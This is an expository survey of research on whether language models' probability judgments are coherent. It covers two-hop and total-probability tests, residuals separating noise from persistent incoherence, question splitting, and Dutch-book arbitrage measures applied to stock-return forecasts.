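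The product counts only cases where the model reaches the country through the correct author. Other authors may lead to the same country, so a coherent model's confidence in the full answer can be higher than the product but never lower. Only a shortfall would show incoherence, but the reported deviation also includes excesses, which a coherent model can produce. Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation could come from the readout instead of the model's beliefs, but the example shows that some of their violations may not be incoherent.

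Chance adds more apparent violations. If the most common answer to both questions had a true frequency of 0.7, two sets of 16 samples would show a higher frequency for the full question about 42 percent of the time. Matta and colleagues reply that taking more samples exposed more inconsistency, since the difference in confidence between paraphrases grew from 0.438 to 0.508 as the number of samples rose from 4 to 16. But that result concerns rewording, and they don't report the same comparison for two-hop questions. In the main experiments, rewording a question changed the sampling frequency by 0.163 on average, so wording may also account for part of the 0.257 deviation.

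### Size, training and written reasoning

Matta and colleagues repeated the tests on nine more models and reported two-hop results for five of them, using sampling frequencies.

| Model | Mean deviation from the product | Monotonicity violations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.320 | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.244 | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.286 | 28.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.273 | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.247 | 23.7% |

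Neither measure improves steadily with model size. The standard errors on the violation rates are 7 to 9 percentage points, which implies that each rate is based on only about 14 to 40 questions, too few to rank the models.

Sensitivity to wording was more clearly related to model size. Within the Llama family, the spread in sampling frequency between paraphrases grew from 0.252 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.625 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Larger models may not be less stable, however, because a small model that rarely gives the same answer twice has low frequencies for every wording, which leaves little room for them to differ.

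To study post-training, the researchers compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with Nemotron, a version further trained on human feedback. Nemotron's calibration error was lower, at 0.325 compared with 0.365, but its AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing. Its deviation from the product was 15 percent larger. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it can't show what such training does in general.

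Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt had the largest effect on deviation from the product rule. In Llama 3 8B, it reduced this deviation from 0.244 to 0.144 and the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that interventions that improve calibration leave violations of the probability rules unchanged. Sensitivity to paraphrase, however, stayed almost the same, at 0.488 compared with 0.498.

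Written reasoning may reduce the deviation because it makes the model name an author before it names a country. The full answer then depends on the first hop, as the product rule assumes, and the model is less likely to reach it without using the author. The improvement could therefore come from a change in how the model answers the full question, not from more coherent beliefs.

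## Direct answers and answers built from intermediate questions

The product in Matta and colleagues' two-hop test counts only one route to an answer. Adding up every route gives an equation that a coherent model must satisfy exactly. If exactly one of the conditions z₁, …, zₙ holds, then for any statement X

P(X) = P(z₁) × P(X given z₁) + … + P(zₙ) × P(X given zₙ)

This is the law of total probability, which generalizes the earlier sum for cold with and without rain. In the novel example, it gives 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90 for Norway, which matches the model's direct answer.

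To test a model with the law, a researcher asks it for P(X) directly, then for the probability of each condition and of X given each condition. The sum on the right is the built-up answer, and it should equal the direct one. Because the built-up answer is a weighted average of the conditional answers, a direct answer higher or lower than all of them is incoherent, whatever probabilities the model gives the conditions.

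### Will the factory close?

Potash (2026) ran this test on seven recent models in *Latent Coherence*. The motivation was Scientist AI, a proposal to train a model whose direct answers agree with those it builds from intermediate questions. The prompts leave out which condition holds, so the model has to infer it from records.

In one item, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Claims like this are true 30 percent of the time. Careful sources are right 85 percent of the time and careless ones 55 percent, and 65 percent of sources are careful. The prompt also lists how often the sources' past reports were correct. Two sources, including the Vigoum Gazette, say the plant will stay open, and the third says it will close. The hidden condition is whether the Gazette is careful.

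| Question | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | 0.307 |
| Is the Gazette careful? | 0.258 |
| Is the Gazette careless? | 0.742 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careless? | 0.374 |

Closure is less likely if the Gazette is careful, because the Gazette reported that the plant would stay open. The answer built from the intermediate questions is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, the same as the direct answer. Potash asked the five questions in separate calls, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

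The residual measures the mismatch in log-odds:

residual = log-odds of the direct answer − log-odds of the built-up answer

If a model got the four intermediate questions right but gave 0.35 as its direct answer, its residual would be about +0.2. Near a probability of 50 percent, a residual of 0.1 is a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. Near 0 or 1, the same residual is a much smaller difference in percentage points, since going from 1 to 2 percent changes the log-odds about as much as going from 33 to 50 percent. Potash replaced answers below 0.01 with 0.01 and answers above 0.99 with 0.99, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite.

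The test used four kinds of item:

| Kind | What the prompt contains | Hidden condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Reports on a claim and the sources' track records | Whether one source is careful |
| Diagnosis | An inspection log for a faulty machine | Which of three faults it has |
| Compound claims | Reports on the parts of a claim | Whether one part is true, or whether one source is careful |
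| Causes | A table of counts, such as batteries by charging method | A third factor, such as the production line |

All but the last kind came in two versions, one that stated every probability as a number and one that used phrases such as "usually" and "most sources are careful". Potash left out items where the correct answer or the probability of a condition was below 0.1 or above 0.9, and items where the condition made little difference to X. Otherwise a model could have passed by answering close to 0 or 1 every time, as the saturated readouts did in Matta and colleagues' study.

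The compound claims resemble two-hop questions but avoid their main flaw, because a full claim is true only if all its parts are, and so it implies each part. Potash took the claims from the HoVer collection and used invented names so that models could not answer from memory. One claim is that a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building and publishes a certain author, whose books cover certain subjects. The correct probability that the publisher publishes the author is 0.487. If it does, the full claim has probability 0.939, and if it doesn't, the full claim is false. The probability of the full claim is therefore 0.487 × 0.939, or about 0.46.

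### How the seven models did

Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table gives the average size of the residual, and the same mismatch in percentage points, on the 90 items that test the law of total probability.

| Model | Mean residual | Difference in points | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 16,900 |
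| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 1,100 |

The two most coherent models were clearly better than the bottom three, but the data don't show which of the two is more coherent. Even Haiku's average difference of 6.1 points is modest compared with the gaps of 10 points or more that Freedman and Toni found for most claims and complements in older models.

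Items about sources and faults were easy when they stated every number, because they required only calculation. No model's mean residual exceeded 0.055 on either kind. Vague wording alone caused little trouble, since six of the seven models stayed between 0.04 and 0.11 on the diagnosis items that used words instead of numbers. The large residuals came from compound claims described in words, where Gemini averaged 0.64 and Haiku 0.80. Those items require a model to judge how reliable several sources are and then how likely several linked statements are to be true together.

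The models passed simpler checks. Their probabilities for the possible conditions nearly always added up to one, with a median error of at most 0.02 for every model. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to exactly one left most of the residual, so it mostly comes from how the models combine the conditions.

On the causal items, only two answers, one from DeepSeek and one from GLM, were off by more than a tiny amount. A table lists 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line, and the question is how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, regardless of its line. Of the batteries that technicians actually charged slowly, 67.35 percent kept their capacity. But most of the slowly charged batteries came from the older line, whose batteries did better with slow charging than the newer line's. Weighting the two lines by their share of all batteries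 gives 60.5 percent. DeepSeek answered every intermediate question correctly, and those answers imply 60.5 percent, but its direct answer was 67.35 percent. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

A residual can come from a model whose answers vary from one request to the next, or from one whose answers contradict each other every time. To separate the two, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The residual for question i in wording k is modelled as

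rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ

where μᵢ is the part that stays the same in every wording and eᵢₖ is random variation with variance σ². The variance of the three residuals, averaged over all questions, estimates σ². The square root of this estimate is the rewording noise.

The mean of a question's three residuals is a better estimate of μᵢ than any one of them, but it still contains some noise. The average of three independent errors has variance σ²/3, so even a perfectly coherent model would have a mean squared average of about σ²/3 instead of zero. Potash therefore subtracts that amount:

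(persistent incoherence)² = mean over questions of (average residual)² − σ²/3

If the right side is negative, persistent incoherence counts as zero.

For example, suppose one model's residuals on a question are +0.6, 0 and −0.6, and another's are +0.5, +0.4 and +0.3. The average absolute residual is 0.4 for both. If every question looked like this, the first model would have rewording noise of 0.6 and no persistent incoherence. The second would have rewording noise of 0.1 and persistent incoherence of √(0.16 − 0.01/3), or about 0.40. Averaging answers across several rewordings would fix the first model's incoherence, but the second model's answers would still be incoherent.

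| Model | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.48 |

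Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual and almost the same noise, but Gemini's persistent incoherence is more than twice GLM's. Potash concludes that GLM is mostly unstable, while Gemini's judgments are inconsistent. This is the best reading of the estimates, but with only 83 sets of answers, their intervals overlap widely. The test detects persistent incoherence in Gemini and not in GLM, but this does not show that the two models differ.

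DeepSeek's persistent incoherence is larger than its mean residual. This is possible because the two measures use different sets of questions, and the persistent measure squares the residuals, so a few large ones account for most of it. DeepSeek's residuals were close to zero on most items, with a median of 0.013, but large on a few.

"Persistent" here means stable across three very similar phrasings. In every conditional question, Potash asked the model to suppose it had learned the condition "from a completely reliable check". If a model misreads that phrase the same way each time, the resulting incoherence counts as persistent, even though another phrasing might remove it. The noise estimate is broader than its name suggests. Potash asked each question once per wording, so the estimate includes variation that would occur even with identical prompts.

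Persistent incoherence could be a constant bias, which a fixed correction would remove, or it could differ from question to question. The square of the persistent incoherence is the squared average residual plus the variance of the persistent part between questions. For Haiku, these terms are 0.14² and 0.32², so most of the incoherence varies between questions and a fixed correction would not help much. The same was true of the other three models in which the test detected persistent incoherence. In the negation tests, by contrast, Jev's separate answers erred in the same direction on almost every item.

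The sign of the average residual also differs between models. On compound claims that stated every number, Haiku's direct answers averaged 0.22 higher than its built-up ones, which would also happen if it overrated conjunctions as people do in the Linda problem. On compound claims described in words, Gemini's direct answers averaged 0.32 lower than its built-up ones.

### Residuals as a warning of error

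Every item has a correct answer, so Potash could check whether incoherent answers were also less accurate. In all seven models, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when the size of the residual was larger, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1, although GPT had only two residuals above 0.5 and Opus only four.

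Arithmetic forces part of this relation. Two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth:

size of residual ≤ error of direct answer + error of built-up answer

A residual of 0.5 therefore means that at least one of the two answers is wrong by 0.25 or more. The inequality doesn't determine which one, so the direct answer need not be worse. But we should still expect the residual to correlate somewhat with the direct answer's error. If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the rank correlation would be about 0.37. This is only a rough benchmark, because both answers depend on how the model interprets the same records, so their errors are not independent. Still, it suggests that much of the observed correlation could arise without any deeper link between incoherence and poor judgment.

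The residual is useful as a warning even if the relation is entirely arithmetical, because a user can compute it without knowing the truth. It is less useful for correcting the answer. When the residual exceeded 0.5, the built-up answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64 percent of the time for Gemini, 38 percent for DeepSeek and 28 percent for Haiku. A user would therefore need to know which answer is usually closer for a given model before choosing between them. A small residual doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both answers can share the same error.

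### Longer reasoning

The two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning, and DeepSeek, which wrote by far the most, came third. The models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared answers from the same model. Across a model's items, the correlation between reasoning length and residual size ranged from −0.22 to +0.25. Difficulty confounds this comparison, because a hard question can lead to both longer reasoning and a larger residual. Comparing the three wordings of the same question removes that problem. Those correlations ranged from −0.08 to +0.13, with no clear effect in any model.

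These results concern natural variation in length. Potash ran each model at a single effort setting (low for Grok, high for GLM and DeepSeek, and medium for the others), so the study doesn't show the effect of raising the effort or switching reasoning off. The results are therefore compatible with Matta and colleagues' finding that asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step brought its answers closer to the product rule.

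### Does splitting the question improve accuracy?

In Potash's test, breaking a hard question into easier ones, as people often recommend, usually did not improve the answer. The answer built from the easier questions was closer to the truth than the direct one on 39 to 49 percent of instances, depending on the model. It lowered the average error for only three models, from 0.73 to 0.66 for Gemini and by 0.01 for GPT and Grok. The percentages make splitting look slightly worse than it was, because the two answers were often nearly identical and a tiny difference determined which was closer.

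The intermediate questions were not always easier. On items that included every number, the average error across models was 0.09 for the direct answer but 0.13 for the probability of the hidden condition. Judging whether the Gazette is careful takes as much inference as judging whether the plant will close, and any mistake in the first judgment carries over into the answer built from it.

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested two decision models on sorting texts into categories and found that splitting the question had larger effects in both directions. The models were Jev and Laya, an open model with about 421 million parameters. Each model first chose from the full list of specific labels. In separate questions, it chose a broad category and then a specific label within each category. The built-up answer for a label is the probability of its category multiplied by the probability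 of the label within that category.

One text was the question "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?" Its correct label is "distance", which is in the category "numeric". Jev gave "distance" a probability of 0.83 from the full list and 0.71 × 1.0 = 0.71 through the category. Laya gave it 0.0001 from the full list, where it gave "sport" a higher probability, and 0.95 through the category.

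| Data set | Jev, full list | Jev, built up | Laya, full list | Laya, built up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (TREC) | 72.2% | 60.4% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Customer requests (CLINC150) | 91.0% | 68.1% | 23.1% | 44.4% |
| Voice commands (MASSIVE) | 83.3% | 66.9% | 23.8% | 33.0% |

The results on customer requests show why accuracy moved in opposite directions for Laya and Jev. Laya did poorly with the full list of 150 labels, and changing their order changed its choice about 62 percent of the time. But when it had picked the right category, it chose the right label from the 15 in that category 84 percent of the time. Jev did well with the full list but picked the right category for only 68 percent of requests. In one extreme case, a customer asked for help paying an electricity bill, and Jev gave "pay bill" a probability of 1.0 from the full list. The data set files that label under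 "banking", but Jev favored the category "utility" and gave "banking" zero, so the probability of "pay bill" built from the intermediate questions was also zero.

An electricity bill is a utility bill in ordinary English, and the broad question didn't show Jev which labels each category contained. The mismatch therefore reflects the category's name more than contradictory beliefs. Joy makes a similar point about the whole study, since the wording, the number of options and their order all changed between questions. Better accuracy didn't always bring better calibration. On the voice commands, Laya's accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points when its answers were built from intermediate questions, but its calibration error rose from 0.046 to 0.124.

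### Whole populations and their parts

Building up answers looked better in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2026), which tested the law on estimates about populations. The researchers split a population in two and kept splitting the parts until they had many small groups. They then asked recent models about each group and combined the estimates, weighting each group by its share of the population. In an invented example, a model estimates that 70 percent of adults support a policy, but also that 60 percent of those under 45 and 50 percent of the rest do. If the two groups are equally large, the group estimates imply 55 percent overall.

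Wolf and colleagues found widespread violations. In a detailed study of prompts describing a type of person, totals built from finer groups were often closer to human data than the direct estimate. They call this pattern the macro fallacy, and attribute it to models encoding relevant facts about subgroups but not reliably using them when asked about the whole population. Consistent with this explanation, a method they call implicit prompting recovered part of the effect.

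Another possible explanation is that errors cancel. If 60 percent of each of two equally large groups support the policy and a model estimates 70 percent for one and 50 percent for the other, its total is exactly right although both group estimates are wrong. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an accurate total can hide large subgroup errors. Errors have more chances to cancel when there are more groups, as long as they don't all point in the same direction. Potash's items had only two or three conditions, so their errors had little chance to cancel. Potash's models also had to estimate the weights, which were the probabilities of the hidden conditions, whereas a researcher can look up the size of an age group in a census.

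Other studies give reason to doubt how much information models have about subgroups. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated people's opinions with a human survey. When one demographic group in the survey favored a position more than another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51. *Population Fidelity* (2026) found that using the survey's overall average for every group was at least as accurate as the models' group estimates in 157 of 164 test combinations. The models didn't have that true average, but they also recovered little of the pattern of differences between groups. These studies used other surveys and prompts, so they don't refute Wolf and colleagues' explanation, but they make cancelling errors a serious alternative. Asking about the whole population many times in different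 words and averaging the answers would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Splitting a population into simulated individuals can make estimates worse. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found that simulated individuals tend to give the same default answer. If 60 percent of a group would say yes and the model gives every member the most likely answer, the estimate will be 100 percent. The paper recommends asking for the whole distribution instead, which avoids this error because the model estimates the share of the group that would say yes. Jang and colleagues' survey test also favored asking directly, with pooled simulated respondents producing about twice the error of a single direct request.

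Intermediate questions can also be about the evidence. Chen et al. (2026), in *LEAP*, built forecasts from likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence under each possible outcome. Suppose two outcomes start out equally likely, and a model assigns a news report a probability of 0.6 under the first and 0.2 under the second. Bayes' rule then gives the first outcome odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. With the same evidence, this method improved most measures of accuracy and calibration. The advantage remained when they controlled for the amount of computation, so asking the model more questions does not fully explain it.

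### Splitting a number at thresholds

A researcher can ask a model for the probability that an unknown number, such as next month's rainfall, will exceed each of several thresholds. Coherent probabilities fall or stay the same as the threshold rises, and the difference between the probabilities at two neighboring thresholds is the probability that the number lies between them. If a model gives 0.80 for more than 10 millimeters, 0.50 for more than 20 and 0.55 for more than 30, its answers imply a probability of −0.05 for the range from 20 to 30.

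*Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) measured such violations in models that make predictions from tables, not in language models. The models estimated the probability that a patient or other subject would survive past each of a series of times. With 20 times, one model broke the rule for 9.1 percent of subjects, and violations became more common as the times moved closer together. The violations were small, with the probability rising by about 0.01 on average. As with "snow on Monday" and "snow on Monday or Tuesday morning", the number of violations depends partly on how close together the questions are.

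Methods for language models often get the distribution in other ways. *OpenEstimate* (2025) fixes the probability and asks the model for the threshold, such as the value that the number has a 5 percent chance of falling below. The model also chooses a type of distribution, such as the normal. Two percentiles determine a normal distribution, so any further ones test whether the model's numbers fit the shape it chose.

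*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) computes threshold probabilities from the model's digit tokens. For a two-digit number and a threshold of 42,

P(above 42) = P(tens digit above 4) + P(tens digit is 4) × P(units digit above 2 given tens digit 4)

If these three probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the result is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. Unlike Merdjanovska and colleagues' expected value, this calculation is exact, because it uses the probabilities of the units digit given the threshold's tens digit. The results for different thresholds can't contradict each other, since they all come from one distribution over written numbers. The result for 42 could still differ from the same model's answer to the direct question of whether the number will exceed 42.

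Thresholds can also apply to the model's own probability. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) shifts the scores of two answer tokens so that the model picks the positive answer only if its original probability for that answer was at least some threshold, such as 0.7. The model's choice shows whether the probability reached the threshold, which the interface may otherwise hide. The question about the world stays the same, so this method can't test whether the model's answers to different questions agree.

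## Dutch-book tests of a whole set of answers

A model's answers to a group of related questions can break several rules of probability at once. Testing each rule separately gives several numbers, and it isn't obvious how to combine them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), an early study of language model forecasts, shows the difficulty. The researchers wanted to find mistakes in answers that nobody can check yet. They reasoned that if two forecasts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants. They scored violations of each rule from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

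| Rule | Size of a violation | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Distance of P(A) + P(not A) from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording leaves the forecast unchanged | Largest difference between two wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals change in only one direction over time | (1 − rank correlation with the year) ÷ 2, for totals that can only rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
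| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | Square root of the difference between the two sides | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20 percent of the strong violations.

The rows are not comparable, so GPT-4's seemingly far worse performance on Bayes' rule than on the other rules may be misleading. Because of the square root, a difference of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation of Bayes' rule, while a negation pair must miss by more than 0.2. Dutch books measure every kind of contradiction in the same unit, the money a bettor can make from it.

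### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a ticket on an event pays $1 if the event happens, and a bettor can buy or sell any number of tickets, including fractions, at the model's probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Let bᵢ be the number of tickets the bettor buys on event i, with a negative number for tickets sold. Let wᵢ be 1 if event i happens and 0 if it does not. Then

profit = b₁(w₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(wₙ − pₙ)

For any finite set of events, some choice of tickets yields a profit in every possible outcome if and only if the probabilities are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar trace this theorem to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). The theorem assumes that several tickets together cost the sum of their separate prices, which philosophers call the package principle.

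One half of the proof assumes the probabilities are coherent, so some distribution over the possible outcomes gives each event its probability pᵢ. Under that distribution, the average of wᵢ is pᵢ, so every term in the profit averages zero, and so does the total. The total profit therefore can't be positive in every outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lehman and Kemeny proved this half independently in 1955.

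The other half uses geometry. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), which credits the approach to de Finetti, treats a list of n probabilities as a point in n-dimensional space. Each possible outcome is also a point, and the coherent points are the weighted averages of these outcome points, which together form a convex shape. If the model's point p lies outside the shape, the proof takes the nearest point inside it, c, and has the bettor hold cᵢ − pᵢ tickets on each event i, buying tickets priced lower in p than in c and selling those priced higher.

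This bet wins in every outcome. A small step from c toward any outcome w stays inside the shape, so it can't end closer to p than c, which is the nearest point in the shape. Every outcome is therefore level with c or on the far side of it from p, so the profit is at least the squared distance between p and c.

In the opening example, a model gave 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, so the bettor sells 0.15 of each ticket. The bettor collects 0.15 × $1.30 = $0.195 and pays out $0.15 on whichever ticket wins. The remaining $0.045 equals the squared distance between the two pairs, 0.15² + 0.15².

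### The largest guaranteed profit

To turn the theorem into a measure, researchers have to limit the bets, since doubling every bet doubles the profit. Andrews and Sarkar allow a total stake of one, counting tickets bought and sold alike, and look for the bet with the largest guaranteed profit. They first list the elementary outcomes, the finest possibilities that the events distinguish. For rain and cold, these are rain with cold, rain without cold, cold without rain, and neither. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The arbitrage profit is the largest number t for which some bet satisfies

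b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ) ≥ t for every outcome j

|b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

This is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a linear quantity within linear limits, which standard software can solve.

Their worked example uses forecasts of a stock's next-day return, z, measured in standard deviations. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that z would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. The best bet is to buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one.

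| | z from −1 to 0 | z from 0 to 1 | Any other z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received for the wide ticket, minus the cost of the narrow ones | 0.0111 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |
| Collected on the narrow tickets | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0 |
| Paid out on the wide ticket | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0 |
| Profit | 0.0111 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |

The model had answered 14 questions about this stock, and the program found these three answers without anyone telling it which rule to check.

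The arbitrage profit is also a distance. For any coherent set of probabilities q, let d be the largest difference between its values and the model's. If outcomes followed q, the bettor would gain at most d per ticket on average, and so at most d in total. A guaranteed profit can't be larger than the average profit, so the arbitrage profit is at most d. This holds for every coherent set, including the one with the smallest d.

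To see that some bet achieves this limit, imagine a game in which the bettor chooses the bets and an opponent chooses a distribution over outcomes to keep the bettor's average profit low. The average is linear in each player's choice, so by the minimax theorem it makes no difference who goes first. If the bettor goes first, the opponent picks the worst outcome for those bets, and the bettor ends up with the guaranteed profit. If the opponent goes first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the event where the two sets of probabilities differ most and gains that difference. The opponent's best choice is then the coherent set closest to the model's answers. Hence

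arbitrage profit = smallest possible value, over all coherent q, of the largest |qᵢ − pᵢ|

Dragonevskiy gives a similar proof and notes that researchers established this equivalence years before anyone applied it to language models. In the stock example, raising each of the two narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount makes them coherent.

The same calculation can summarize the invented answers to the substance-abuse screening item, which failed all seven of Li and colleagues' checks. The coherent set closest to all twelve probabilities gives 0.02 to entailment, 0.365 to neutral and 0.615 to contradiction. The largest change it requires to any answer is 0.075, so that is the arbitrage profit. A bettor can earn it by selling half a ticket on "neutral" at the yes-or-no price of 0.44 and buying half a ticket at the multiple-choice price of 0.29.

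Nobody actually bets against a language model at these prices, and Andrews and Sarkar say that their profits measure incoherence, not financial returns. In terms of distance, a profit of 0.075 means that at least one answer must change by at least 7.5 percentage points before the set can be coherent. Philosophers have also separated coherence from money. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* compares a person who is more confident in P than in "P or Q" with one who believes P and disbelieves "P or Q". Both fall short of ideal rationality in much the same way, even if neither places a bet.

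But some incoherence is excusable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who has no idea whether a complicated statement is a logical truth. A confidence of 0.5 seems reasonable, although a bettor could exploit it if the statement is a logical truth. This excuse doesn't apply to two ranges and their union, because anyone who sees the questions together can easily tell how they are related.

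### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar used these methods on 100 stock-days, each a combination of a stock and a date between August and December 2025. The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, without naming the company. The researchers split the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. An event is any set of these ranges, so there are 2⁴ = 16 events. They left out the impossible event and the certain one, and asked about each of the remaining 14 in a separate session.

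They collected 365,100 answers across all their experiments, mostly from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights. They chose it partly because it seemed unusually coherent in early trials, and partly because it was released before the dates in the sample, so it could not have learned the outcomes in training.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with a mean profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6. The models reported four decimal places, so rounding could explain a profit of no more than 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean profit of 0.199. On an average stock-day, at least one of its 14 answers would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent.

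The profits differed by a factor of almost 100, but the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and 32 differed clearly in Brier score.

Part of this contrast arises because daily returns are hard to predict. If they followed a normal distribution with the same spread as before, a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would still expect a Brier score of about 0.205, and few models could do much better than that.

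The two measures also respond differently to the same mistake. Suppose 12 of a model's 14 answers are coherent, but its probabilities for one event and its complement are each 0.2 too high. The arbitrage profit is 0.2, about as high as Mistral's average. Correcting both answers would lower the average Brier score by only 2 × 0.2² ÷ 14, or about 0.006, because the errors are squared and then averaged over all 14 answers. A high arbitrage profit therefore shows that the set contains a large contradiction, but not that the forecasts are bad overall.

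Researchers can also score coherence without waiting for outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about one-day returns two, five and ten years after each date, and found mean profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. Each was more than three times the profit for next-day returns, although the events had the same logical structure.

### The choice of questions

The arbitrage profit depends on which events the researcher asks about. Adding an event can raise the profit but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new ticket. In the screening item, the nine yes-or-no answers alone allow a profit of 0.05, and adding the three multiple-choice probabilities raises it to 0.075.

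The profit also depends on the number of options. If a model's probabilities for k mutually exclusive options add up to 1 + g, and one of the options must be true, selling 1/k of a ticket on each option earns g/k. A total of 1.3 therefore earns 0.15 with two options but only 0.03 with ten. A difference between a profit of 0.03 in one study and 0.15 in another is weak evidence of which model is more coherent unless both studies used the same set of events. Andrews and Sarkar's ranking of models avoids this problem because every model answered the same 14 questions.

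They also studied the effect of linking events in an experiment where the prompt showed the returns of two stocks. The questions covered 14 events for each stock and 16 combinations, such as both stocks falling by more than one standard deviation. Without the combinations, nothing connects the two sets of 14, and the profit on all 28 questions is the larger of the two separate profits. Adding the combinations raised the mean profit by 0.0024, more than GPT-OSS-120B's entire profit in the basic test.

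Part of that increase could come from having more questions. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were linked. Every set had the four ranges for one stock and four combinations with the other stock. In a linked set, the four combinations covered every way in which one of the ranges could occur, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In a dispersed set, each combination belonged to a different range, so this constraint didn't apply. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days. The model's separate answers about combinations thus failed to add up to its answers about single events, just as Potash's direct and built-up answers disagreed.

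Asking about many linked events can make the calculation too large. Twenty unrelated events distinguish more than a million outcomes, and Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large set. Andrews and Sarkar limited the calculation by building all their events from a few ranges, so even four days of returns have only 4⁴ = 256 outcomes. Dragonevskiy instead limits the bettor to small groups of statements. This is much faster but can miss contradictions, as with the three job applicants who each had a probability of 0.5. No bet on two of the applicants guarantees a profit, but a bet on all three guarantees 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.17.

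### Remarks, repetition and asking everything at once

The wording of the prompt affected the results even when the events stayed the same. Andrews and Sarkar ran these experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, so other models may behave differently.

| Change to the prompt or procedure | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Add how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count those frequencies itself and start from them | Much higher |
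| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask all 14 questions together | Nearly zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |

The first two rows point to inconsistent counting as a possible source of error. When the prompt supplied the frequencies, every session started from the same numbers, but when the model had to count for itself, it could base its answers on different counts in different sessions.

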